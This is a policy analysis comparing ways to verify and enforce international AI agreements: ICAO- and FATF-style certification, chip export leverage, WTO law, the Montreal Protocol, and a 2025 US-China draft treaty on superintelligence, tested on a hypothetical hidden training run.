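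A state that lost its certificate would want somewhere to appeal, but the models offer little guidance. Under the aviation treaty, a government can take a dispute to ICAO's Council, and either side can appeal the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice. Qatar brought such a dispute against Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states, which then appealed to the court, arguing that the Council could not hear it. But this procedure settles disagreements about the treaty, and a poor audit may not involve one. The FATF has no court, so a listed state has to carry out a plan of reforms and persuade the members that it has done so. An appeals panel for AI would also need a rule on whether a state keeps its certificate during an appeal. If it does, a guilty state could drag out the case, but if it doesn't, an innocent state might be shut out of its export markets for months.

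### What aviation audits and financial lists have changed

ICAO audits eight areas of a government's work, including aviation law, licensing and the resolution of safety problems, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself, but national regulators can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if their government falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

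In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand, whose regulator had not checked its airlines properly. The FAA, the American regulator, downgraded the country that December, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. In response, Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

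The FATF judges both laws and results. As Ho and colleagues note, such bodies sometimes check whether governments enforce their own rules. The FATF's method includes 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve. States with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they carry out reforms, and the worst cases go on a "black list". Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023 and was still listed in June 2026, according to *grey and black list june 2026* (2026), a copy of the lists from Albania's financial intelligence unit. Another listed state must show, among other things, that it is investigating and prosecuting more money launderers.

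Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Julia Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listed states were also quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. Banks did much of the enforcing because they treated listed countries as risky.

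The evidence on what happens after a law passes is less encouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. International standards require such firms to ask for proof of identity. Firms in tax havens, which had faced the threat of blacklisting for years, asked for it more often than firms in rich democracies, and American firms were among the laxest. FATF assessors criticised the United States in 2016 for letting people hide who owned a company, but the FATF has never listed it. Lists seem to influence governments that need access to other countries' markets, but to have much less effect on the United States, whose market everyone else needs.

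Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This supports the IAIO less than it appears to, because a treaty about trade may be easier to comply with than one that uses trade to enforce something else.

### Chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards. The model for this agreement is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states without IAEA safeguards.

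| | International AI Organisation | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Governments' laws and regulators | Companies and data centres, at first remotely |
| What a compliant state gains | Access to certified markets, and possibly to chips | Access to advanced chips and a share in AI's benefits |
| Who has to enforce | Every large importer of AI products | The few states that make chips and chip equipment |

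Belfield sees the difference between inspecting governments and inspecting companies as a matter of degree. He also points out that the bodies the IAIO draws on have no accompanying non-proliferation agreement. The IAIO's optional ban on chip exports would serve some of the same purposes as such an agreement, so the two designs are more alike than one would expect from the institutions they are modelled on.

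Chips make a good reward because few states need to cooperate in withholding them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in production. Many of those steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that supplier states control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state that loses its supply falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has. Belfield thinks a register could begin with reports from only six companies. Later chips could contain a processor that needs regular permission to keep working, which would let members penalise a violator at once.

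Without such a processor, the penalty works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running and could still complete a forbidden training run. Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computing power. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better methods or training spread across many sites changed that.

He answers three other objections. He says that smuggling already happens under American export controls and that most assessments found it small. He accepts that the agreement might seem unfair in the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, but argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips that export controls had cut off.

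American policy has since weakened the last argument. The United States now licenses H200 sales to some Chinese buyers without any agency certifying China's AI regulation, and states have less reason to comply if they can buy the chips anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats an earlier American export rule as a sign that governments are willing to make access conditional on verified compliance, even though the United States withdrew the rule in May 2025. The withdrawal seems at least as good a sign that governments are unwilling to impose that condition.

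### Whether trade law allows the bans

A government that barred AI products from an uncertified WTO member would probably break two GATT rules. One forbids most bans on imports and exports, and the other requires each member to treat similar goods from all other members alike. AI systems used over the internet are usually services, for which a government's duties depend partly on which sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers.

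The obvious defence is that the other state broke an AI agreement. Mexico tried a similar argument in *Mexico – Soft Drinks*. It had imposed a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt sales of American corn syrup. Mexico said that the United States had broken the North American Free Trade Agreement by restricting Mexican sugar, and had then blocked a panel from hearing the complaint. It relied on Article XX(d) of the GATT, a general exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations".

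In 2006 the Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" in Article XX(d) means a country's domestic law, not another state's international obligations. It reasoned that Mexico's reading would let any member decide for itself that another had broken a treaty and then restrict its trade, and would require WTO judges to rule on treaties outside their competence. A government using Article XX(d) would therefore do better to argue that it was enforcing its own AI safety law on domestic and foreign products alike.

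Some international lawyers argue that states keep an older right, under customary law, to take *countermeasures*, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to press a wrongdoer to return to compliance. Even if the lawyers are right, countermeasures are allowed only in response to a breach, and a state that never joined the AI agreement has not breached it.

Article XX(b) is more promising because it allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. That would fit the risk that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, though not the risk of biased hiring software. The defence can succeed even if experts disagree, since the Appellate Body accepted in a 2001 dispute over asbestos that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. But the measure must contribute to its aim, and it fails if a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.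 The opening words of Article XX also forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail.

Those words decided *US – Shrimp*, the case most like the IAIO proposal. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that it had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. It had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country was not certified. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried to negotiate an agreement with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

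An IAIO ban would therefore have a better chance in a WTO dispute if states could meet the standards in their own way and had all received a genuine invitation to join. Safe products from uncertified states are harder to deal with, because IAIO members would exclude them because of their origin. Letting makers prove that their products were safe would make the ban easier to defend, but somebody would have to audit individual companies, and the governments of uncertified states would feel less pressure to improve their laws.

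A member might also invoke the security exception, but panels have required an emergency in international relations, and a friendly state with lax AI rules hardly creates one. For now, the legal risk is limited in practice because a government that lost a case over an AI ban could appeal to the blocked Appellate Body, and the ruling would have no effect.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

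The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later also banned exports to them. The parties could exempt a non-party if they determined that it was keeping to the limits, which addresses part of the complaint in *US – Shrimp*. No government ever challenged the restrictions under the GATT or at the WTO, and every UN member has joined the treaty.

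The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, since staying outside cost a country more as others joined. For AI, suppose a state earns $20 billion a year from AI exports and would spend $8 billion a year to meet the IAIO's standards. If certified states buy 30 per cent of those exports, the state loses $6 billion by staying out, which is less than it would spend on compliance, so it doesn't join. If they buy 60 per cent, it would lose $12 billion, so it joins. Joining saves the state money once certified states buy more than 40 per cent of its exports. A founding group of small markets might never reach that share, however good its standards were.

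The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. Rich countries paid poorer ones to change their factories, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that American industry supported the treaty because it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, and they expect AI companies under strict regulation to want the same.

Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical. The parties to the protocol also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The IAIO would face the same difficulty from the start, because nobody can tell by examining a car part whether an uncertified AI system helped to design it. Trager and colleagues describe the records that follow certified timber from the forest to the shop, and say that similar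 records are becoming possible for digital files. These might work for an AI model sold as a product, but they would be very burdensome for everything made with its help.

### Fisheries as a test for AI rules inside the WTO

If states put AI rules into the WTO itself, its members could agree on trade penalties in advance. A possible precedent is the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which WTO members adopted in 2022 after 21 years of negotiation and which entered into force in September 2025. Its purpose is largely environmental, but it relies on dispute rules that governments wrote for trade. *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* (Auld, Del Savio and Feris, 2024) argues that this makes it largely unenforceable.

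Their main worry is the size of the penalty. In early disputes over prohibited subsidies, arbitrators based retaliation on the amount of the subsidy. In 2003 they set it at 120 per cent of that amount, after Canada said that it would not withdraw support for its aircraft industry. In the cotton dispute, arbitrators based retaliation on the harm to Brazil's trade. If future arbitrators do the same, a country that has lost no trade may have no right to retaliate, even while another country's subsidised fleet depletes the fish stocks they share.

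A forbidden training run might endanger every country without reducing any country's exports, so retaliation based on lost trade could be zero. If arbitrators followed the Canadian award, they could allow $1.2 billion of retaliation for a run that cost $1 billion. That would not deter a government that expected to gain $10 billion from the run.

Auld and colleagues also say that subsidy disputes have one of the highest rates of non-compliance in the WTO, and that panels miss the shorter deadlines for prohibited subsidies. The fisheries agreement is unfinished, and members have until September 2029, four years after it entered into force, to agree on comprehensive rules. Auld and colleagues would add faster procedures, other ways of settling disputes, and retaliation adapted to the agreement's purpose. Governments could include all of these in an AI agreement from the start, but adding it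 to the WTO would in practice require consensus, so any member could block it.

### Whether certification can bind the leading states

The main objection to the IAIO is that it would have the least power over the most important states. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips and make many of the leading models. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up those products or ignore their own rules. The most likely substitutes are Chinese models, and China might not have a certificate either.

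Trager and colleagues reply that leading states would gain from joining. Their companies would keep access to a world market with consistent rules, and their regulators would protect commercial secrets. These states would also be safer from accidents elsewhere and from the public backlash, which can spread across borders as it did against nuclear power after Chernobyl.

Aviation gives this reply some support. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China and then Europe grounded the model before the FAA did. Large importers were willing to reject a product that the leading state's regulator still considered safe. But airlines had other aircraft to fly, and the grounding did not require them to give up all American aircraft.

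The reply also applies only to companies that sell abroad. A government that trains a model for its own use does not need an export market. The IAIO would also not cover military systems, so a state could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that defence exemptions are common in national law too, recurring across the countries it studied. Governments often do not publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

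Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal because arms control is slow and often fails, and they do not want it to delay civilian rules. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion, so starting with companies made sense. They also expect experience with civilian monitoring to help with military agreements later. These are good reasons to certify how states regulate commercial products, but a cap on training would have to cover governments' own projects from the start.

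## The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence: fast rulings by a council led by the United States and China

A draft treaty from 2025 would apply the same limits to governments' own AI projects as to companies'. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles and explain their reasons for each in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders believe that building superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. The draft defines *superintelligence* as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It is meant to stop anyone from creating one until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

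A coalition led by the United States and China would verify compliance, rule on violations and call for sanctions. The draft sets deadlines of hours or days, and it allows military force if a ruling would come too late. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet. They describe stages that could lead to it, starting with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these steps.

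### What states would have to give up

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

Developers have already completed many training runs that the draft would ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but training a successor on the same scale would require an exemption, such as one for medicine or self-driving cars.

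States would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. The head of the coalition's technical staff could tighten the limits immediately, for thirty days. The United States and China would then have to agree to keep the change.

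The draft treaty counts unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This would make adjudication much simpler, because adjudicators would only have to establish what the developer did, which avoids part of Brundage's "last mile" problem. But a training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's would then fall into the same legal category as a project that could destroy humanity, and it could expose a state to military force.

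### How the Executive Council would vote

The coalition would have an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Executive Council would start with the United States and China and could admit other members. It would set policy, fund the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the Technical Body's Director-General. The Technical Body would keep the chip register, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the technical rules, but any Executive Council member could veto its decisions. For instance, a member could veto a decision that a data centre must switch off that member's chips because nobody could verify their use.

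Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions by the Executive Council but does not define the word. Article XI lists what the Council may do once it has found that a state broke the agreement, but sets no separate voting rule for that finding. Read naturally, the draft requires consensus for a finding of non-compliance, since it opens the way to penalties. A lawyer could argue that a finding only states a fact and is therefore not "proactive", but the draft would then have no voting rule for findings.

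A majority rule would make no difference, because with two members a majority still requires both votes. If the draft excluded the accused state from the vote, the other founding member would be both accuser and sole judge. Only a larger council could solve this problem, because two rivals cannot rule impartially on each other.

Together, the two governments could rule against any other state, and either could protect an ally from such a ruling. They could also amend the treaty without the consent of its other members. Scher and colleagues defend these powers on the grounds that they reflect who leads in AI and that a small council can respond faster. But countries such as India and France would be accepting obligations that two other governments could rewrite, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of states without nuclear weapons.

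### From a complaint to a penalty

Articles X and XI set out the procedure:

1. A party tells another that it suspects a violation, and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask the Executive Council to decide the matter. The Technical Body may collect documents and hold closed technical sessions.
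3. The Executive Council may call a *challenge inspection*, which is an inspection of a suspected site, normally at another party's request. The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

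Under the draft, inspectors could reach a site six days after a complaint, and a party with urgent evidence could request an inspection without waiting for an answer. At the WTO, a complainant normally has to wait 60 days before it can ask for a panel. But the draft sets deadlines only for the accused state, not for the Executive Council, so a council member could stall a case without openly vetoing it.

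No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that could hide a forbidden cluster, and one of them does. If inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it that year. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50 per cent. The draft therefore relies heavily on tips, and offers whistleblowers asylum, safe travel and protection from confidentiality clauses.

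Two details would help a cheating state. Both the accused state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, so the accused could argue over names unless the parties had already agreed on a list. Also, 24 hours is plenty of time to delete records or send a copy of a model elsewhere over a network, which a search of departing lorries would not prevent.

### Who can stop a challenge inspection

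A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of a site in their own country. Challenge inspections would be hardest to authorise in the two countries most likely to carry out a dangerous training run.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, but the convention puts the burden on those who want to stop an inspection. Under Article IX, any party can request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the 41-member executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.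 If both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and nine that decline to stop the inspection are enough to let it proceed.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also removes the veto. Its council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could send inspectors to any party's territory with eight votes.

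| | US-China draft | Version on the book's website | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states | 41 states |
| What an inspection needs | Consensus | A majority | One state's request, unless three-quarters of the council vote against |
| Whether the accused can vote | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, if it has a seat | No |
| Time to answer a concern | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |

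The majority rule would make violations easier to expose, but it would probably make the United States and China less willing to join. The United States already blocks appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose rulings concern tariffs and subsidies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the stronger right to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested one in the 28 years since the convention took effect.

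Governments had good reason to consider requesting a challenge inspection in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for years, and in April 2018 a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as "uncharted territory", and no government made one.

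President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities cooperated with inspectors. In January 2026, according to the OPCW (2026), a team visited a military base that held undeclared items. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by May inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other chemical munitions at further sites. The possibility of a challenge inspection had evidently not persuaded Assad's government to declare these weapons, and such an inspection might not have found them, because the accuser would have had to know where to send the inspectors.

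Several things probably discourage governments from using their right to demand an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The OPCW's council may also make an accuser that abused the right pay some of the costs, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The OPCW adds that the convention was written for a different political environment, and that governments have preferred to request other kinds of missions. Preparations are also incomplete, as 51 states had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use by May 2025.

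Under the US-China draft, an accuser would have the same reasons to hesitate, and would also have to persuade both Washington and Beijing. A quota of inspections would work better. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared bases without asking permission each time. An AI treaty could let each founding member order ten of the 20 annual inspections on the other's territory. Routine inspections would also be less of an accusation. However, New START's quota did not cover undeclared sites, and no quota can force a state to admit inspectors. Russia stopped admitting them in 2022, despite the treaty.

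### Separate American and Chinese verification

The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Parties would promise not to interfere with this intelligence gathering or deliberately hide anything from it. The draft also provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres, so the veto would matter mainly for undeclared ones.

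Nuclear arms control offers some support for this arrangement. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission overseeing START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, decided by consensus and still resolved disputes about compliance. Each side could count most of the other's missiles from space and could stop reducing its own if it saw cheating, so neither needed a formal finding to protect itself.

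This can break down, as it did under the later treaty, New START. Russia stopped attending the joint commission in 2021 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the warhead limits, but without inspections neither could fully check the other.

A small data centre is also much harder to see than a missile silo. If American intelligence suspected a hidden cluster in China and Chinese officials denied it, the two verification efforts would produce opposing accounts, with no agreed way to choose between them. Other members would have to decide which power to believe, because the draft does not guarantee them the same access to the evidence. Washington or Beijing could learn of a danger through separate verification, but other governments would lack the common finding that helps them justify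 a sanction.

### Force before or without a ruling

Article XII lets any party take what the draft calls *Protective Actions* when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a state that never joined. The party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

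The draft treats these measures as a last resort. Outside emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Executive Council reviews the action and can penalise a party for excessive action.

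The draft treaty does not require a ruling before an attack, so the attacking state would judge its own evidence. The snapback procedure in the Iran deal worked similarly, but it only restored sanctions. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could probably also block an adverse review, because the review would be another Executive Council decision.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force against a project they thought could kill everyone, regardless of a treaty's terms. Writing the threat into the treaty makes it clearer to a government tempted to cheat, and allows the treaty to limit what other governments may do. Moving chips into known facilities also makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues want the threat to deter even a government that expects its superintelligence to be beneficial, because the danger of the technology would not deter such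 a government.

An attack can deter more strongly than a trade sanction because it can destroy what the cheating state hoped to gain. Let p be the probability that others detect the project and destroy it in time. The state then complies when

p × loss > (1 − p) × gain

If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of an attack after detection is 0.5, p is 0.4 and the loss must exceed 1.5 times the gain, compared with 3.6 times for the trade sanction in the opening example. But states that attack without a ruling are more likely to hit a state that has complied. If a compliant state faced a 10 per cent risk of attack, the loss would have to exceed twice the gain.

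Such mistakes could be common. Suppose one suspicious site in 20 hides a forbidden project, and the evidence looks convincing for 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. If a state attacked every site where the evidence looked convincing, about half of its attacks would hit innocent sites. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, after a soil sample led officials to believe it was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, and no independent inquiry has confirmed that the factory made the ingredient.

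The other figure in the calculation, a 50 per cent chance of attack, might be realistic for a small state but is hard to believe for the United States or China, since either could respond with nuclear weapons. Under the draft, parties would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. A government whose largest data centre had just been bombed might well break that promise, and states outside the treaty would never have made it. Fear of attack could also lead states to leave chips off the register.

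Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how dangerous the forbidden project is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and someone who expects a project to carry that risk might reasonably accept some risk of war to stop it. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit on training below the level they consider dangerous, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Bombing would therefore be hardest to justify in response to early violations, when a project is easiest to stop.

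The draft's legal case for using force is weak. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but training a model would rarely count as one. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor, although Israel had claimed self-defence.

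The draft's commentary also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but that chapter gives the Security Council, not individual states, the power to use force. Its other precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it.

Parties to the treaty might consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, though lawyers would dispute whether that consent still counted if the government objected at the time of the attack. Non-parties would not have consented, and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it even if the United States and China agreed.

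### Leaving the treaty

A party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same condition as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with about three months under those treaties. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

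These terms are meant to prevent countries from doing what North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear plants. But a government that wants to leave to build more powerful AI has little reason to surrender its chips first. If it refused, the other parties would have to resort to sanctions or force.

The withdrawal terms are also harsh on a state that leaves because another state has cheated. If China discovered a secret American training run, it could withdraw lawfully only by disabling its AI data centres or handing them over on terms that the United States had to approve. China would probably keep the chips and stop complying instead.

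Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. This would avoid bombing, but in an unrelated crisis either side could cripple much of the other's economy, and would have a reason to act first. Alternatively, the chips could need regular permission to keep working, like those Belfield describes, except that several parties would have to give it. This seems safer, because the parties could restore permission once they had settled their dispute.

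## One suspected violation under four designs

Suppose a state has filled an undeclared data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. An employee tells a foreign government that the chips are being used to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Grid data show that the site draws about 20 megawatts, which is consistent with 20,000 chips in heavy use. The state replies that it uses the chips to answer questions for paying customers.

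At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the run would take about three and a half days. Suppose also that the state has promised to ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s, as in the draft treaty. The run would pass the FLOP limit after about 28 hours. These obligations are the same under every design, so any difference in the outcome comes from the institutions. The accused is a medium-sized state without a veto, and the tip arrives just as the run starts.

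### What the tip and the power data show

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* suggests using a data centre's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many FLOP it has performed. The estimate would show heavy use of the chips, but serving customers could also explain that. A government could also hide the energy consumption by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

The employee may know what the chips are doing, but one person can be mistaken or have a grudge. The same paper considers paying for verified tips and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people received $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Rewards of that size would bring in more tips, and probably more false ones. A determined government can also stop its staff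 from contacting anyone, so the paper suggests that inspectors interview them regularly in person.

Most of the evidence that could test the state's explanation is inside the building. If the chips serve customers, there should be logs of customer requests and a steady flow of data in and out. In a training run, most of the traffic passes between the chips. Foreign governments could check part of the explanation without the state's consent by finding the customers and tracing their payments.

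### The case under each design

| | WTO-like court | IAEA-like inspectorate | Certification body | US-China draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start the case | Any member | The inspectorate, often after a member's tip | Presumably the organisation, on its own or after a complaint | Any party |
| Who gathers evidence | The complainant; the panel can ask for more | Inspectors, helped by members' intelligence | The accused state's regulator, then outside auditors | American and Chinese intelligence, technical staff and inspectors |
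| Who bears the burden of proof | The complainant | In practice the accused, which must let inspectors verify its account | The accused, which must show that its regulator works | Not stated, but an undeclared cluster is a breach whatever its use |
| Who decides | Panellists, then appeal judges | A board of 35 states, by majority | A board whose voting rule is still open | The United States and China, by consensus |
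| Who can block | Nobody, if the appeals court has judges | Nobody can block a finding; five states can each block UN sanctions | Depends on the voting rule | Either government |
| How long it takes | About 15 months to a ruling and over three years to a sanction | 51 days to a finding against North Korea, but almost two years for Iran | Perhaps six months, judging by Thailand's aviation case | Six days to an inspection; no deadline for a ruling |
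| What sanction follows | Retaliation based on the complainant's lost trade | Loss of assistance, then whatever the Security Council agrees | Import bans, and perhaps a ban on chip sales | Surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions, or force |

The court's times are based on everyone meeting the deadlines. The WTO has a faster track for urgent cases, such as disputes over perishable goods. A complainant may request a panel after 20 days, and the panel should aim to report within three months. That adds up to about 110 days, in which the chips could repeat the run more than thirty times.

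A WTO-like panel could handle the evidence reasonably well. The complainant has named a site and a date, so the panel would know which customer logs to request and could count a refusal against the state. Its remedies would be weaker. The state could declare its chips before the deadline for compliance and face no penalty for the run. If it kept breaking the rules, the authorised retaliation might be zero, because the complainant had lost no exports. The panel could tell the state to delete the model, but nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy.

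An inspectorate could request access on the first day. If the state agreed, inspectors would only have to count the chips to show that it had broken its duty to declare them. They might not be able to prove that the training run took place, because the state could delete the model and logs before they arrived. If the state refused, it could hardly deny that the data centre exists, since the site is twice the size at which satellite analysis has worked well. The board could find the state in breach because inspectors could not verify its account, as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea 51 days after the agency requested access. That is long enough for fourteen such training runs, and any sanctions would still need Security Council approval.

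The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose would judge the government rather than the data centre. Ho and colleagues place this kind of monitoring between self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, and inspections like the IAEA's. If a company was secretly training the model, the state could punish the company and keep its certificate, but if the defence ministry was responsible, the case would fall outside the body's mandate. For other sites, auditors could ask why the regulator had missed a 20-megawatt data centre, since missing it would suggest weak oversight whatever the chips were doing. Losing the certificate could cost the state more than a WTO award would, but the resulting ban would also hurt AI exporters who had nothing to do with the training run.

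The draft treaty is the only one of the four that could plausibly stop the run in time. Under its normal procedure, inspectors would arrive two and a half days after the run had ended. Even after an urgent request, the state would have 24 hours to admit them, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree in less than four hours for the inspection to begin before the run passed the limit.

Scher and colleagues include two rules that help here. A state that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must stop and report it, and may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. Operators must also switch off chips whose use the Technical Body cannot verify, so the story about customers would not be enough to keep them running. The first rule would be useful if a company had deceived its government, but a government that had ordered the run would ignore it.

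Under every design, the duty to declare chips is more likely to be enforced successfully than the limit on training. The training run lasts only days, but buying 20,000 chips and connecting 20 megawatts of power takes months, and the chips are still there afterwards. If an agreement made undeclared chips a serious breach, inspectors could act before training began, and adjudicators would not have to determine what the chips had computed.

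### What each design requires

- A court needs precise rules, including a definition of a training run, and trade that the accused values. The agreement would also have to set penalties that do not depend on lost exports.
- An inspectorate needs something to measure, access to it, and intelligence from outside. Chips are measurable enough at this scale. With 1,000 chips the same run would take about ten weeks, at a site that satellites would probably miss, so more would depend on the employee.
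- A certification body needs market power. Certified states must buy a large share of the accused state's AI exports and be willing to do without its products.
- The draft treaty needs the United States and China to agree on each case, and in this one to agree within hours.

### If the accused is a great power

Now suppose the data centre is in the United States or China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Epoch AI's finding that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. An extra 20 megawatts would be harder to notice in either country, and few other states could do without both as suppliers.

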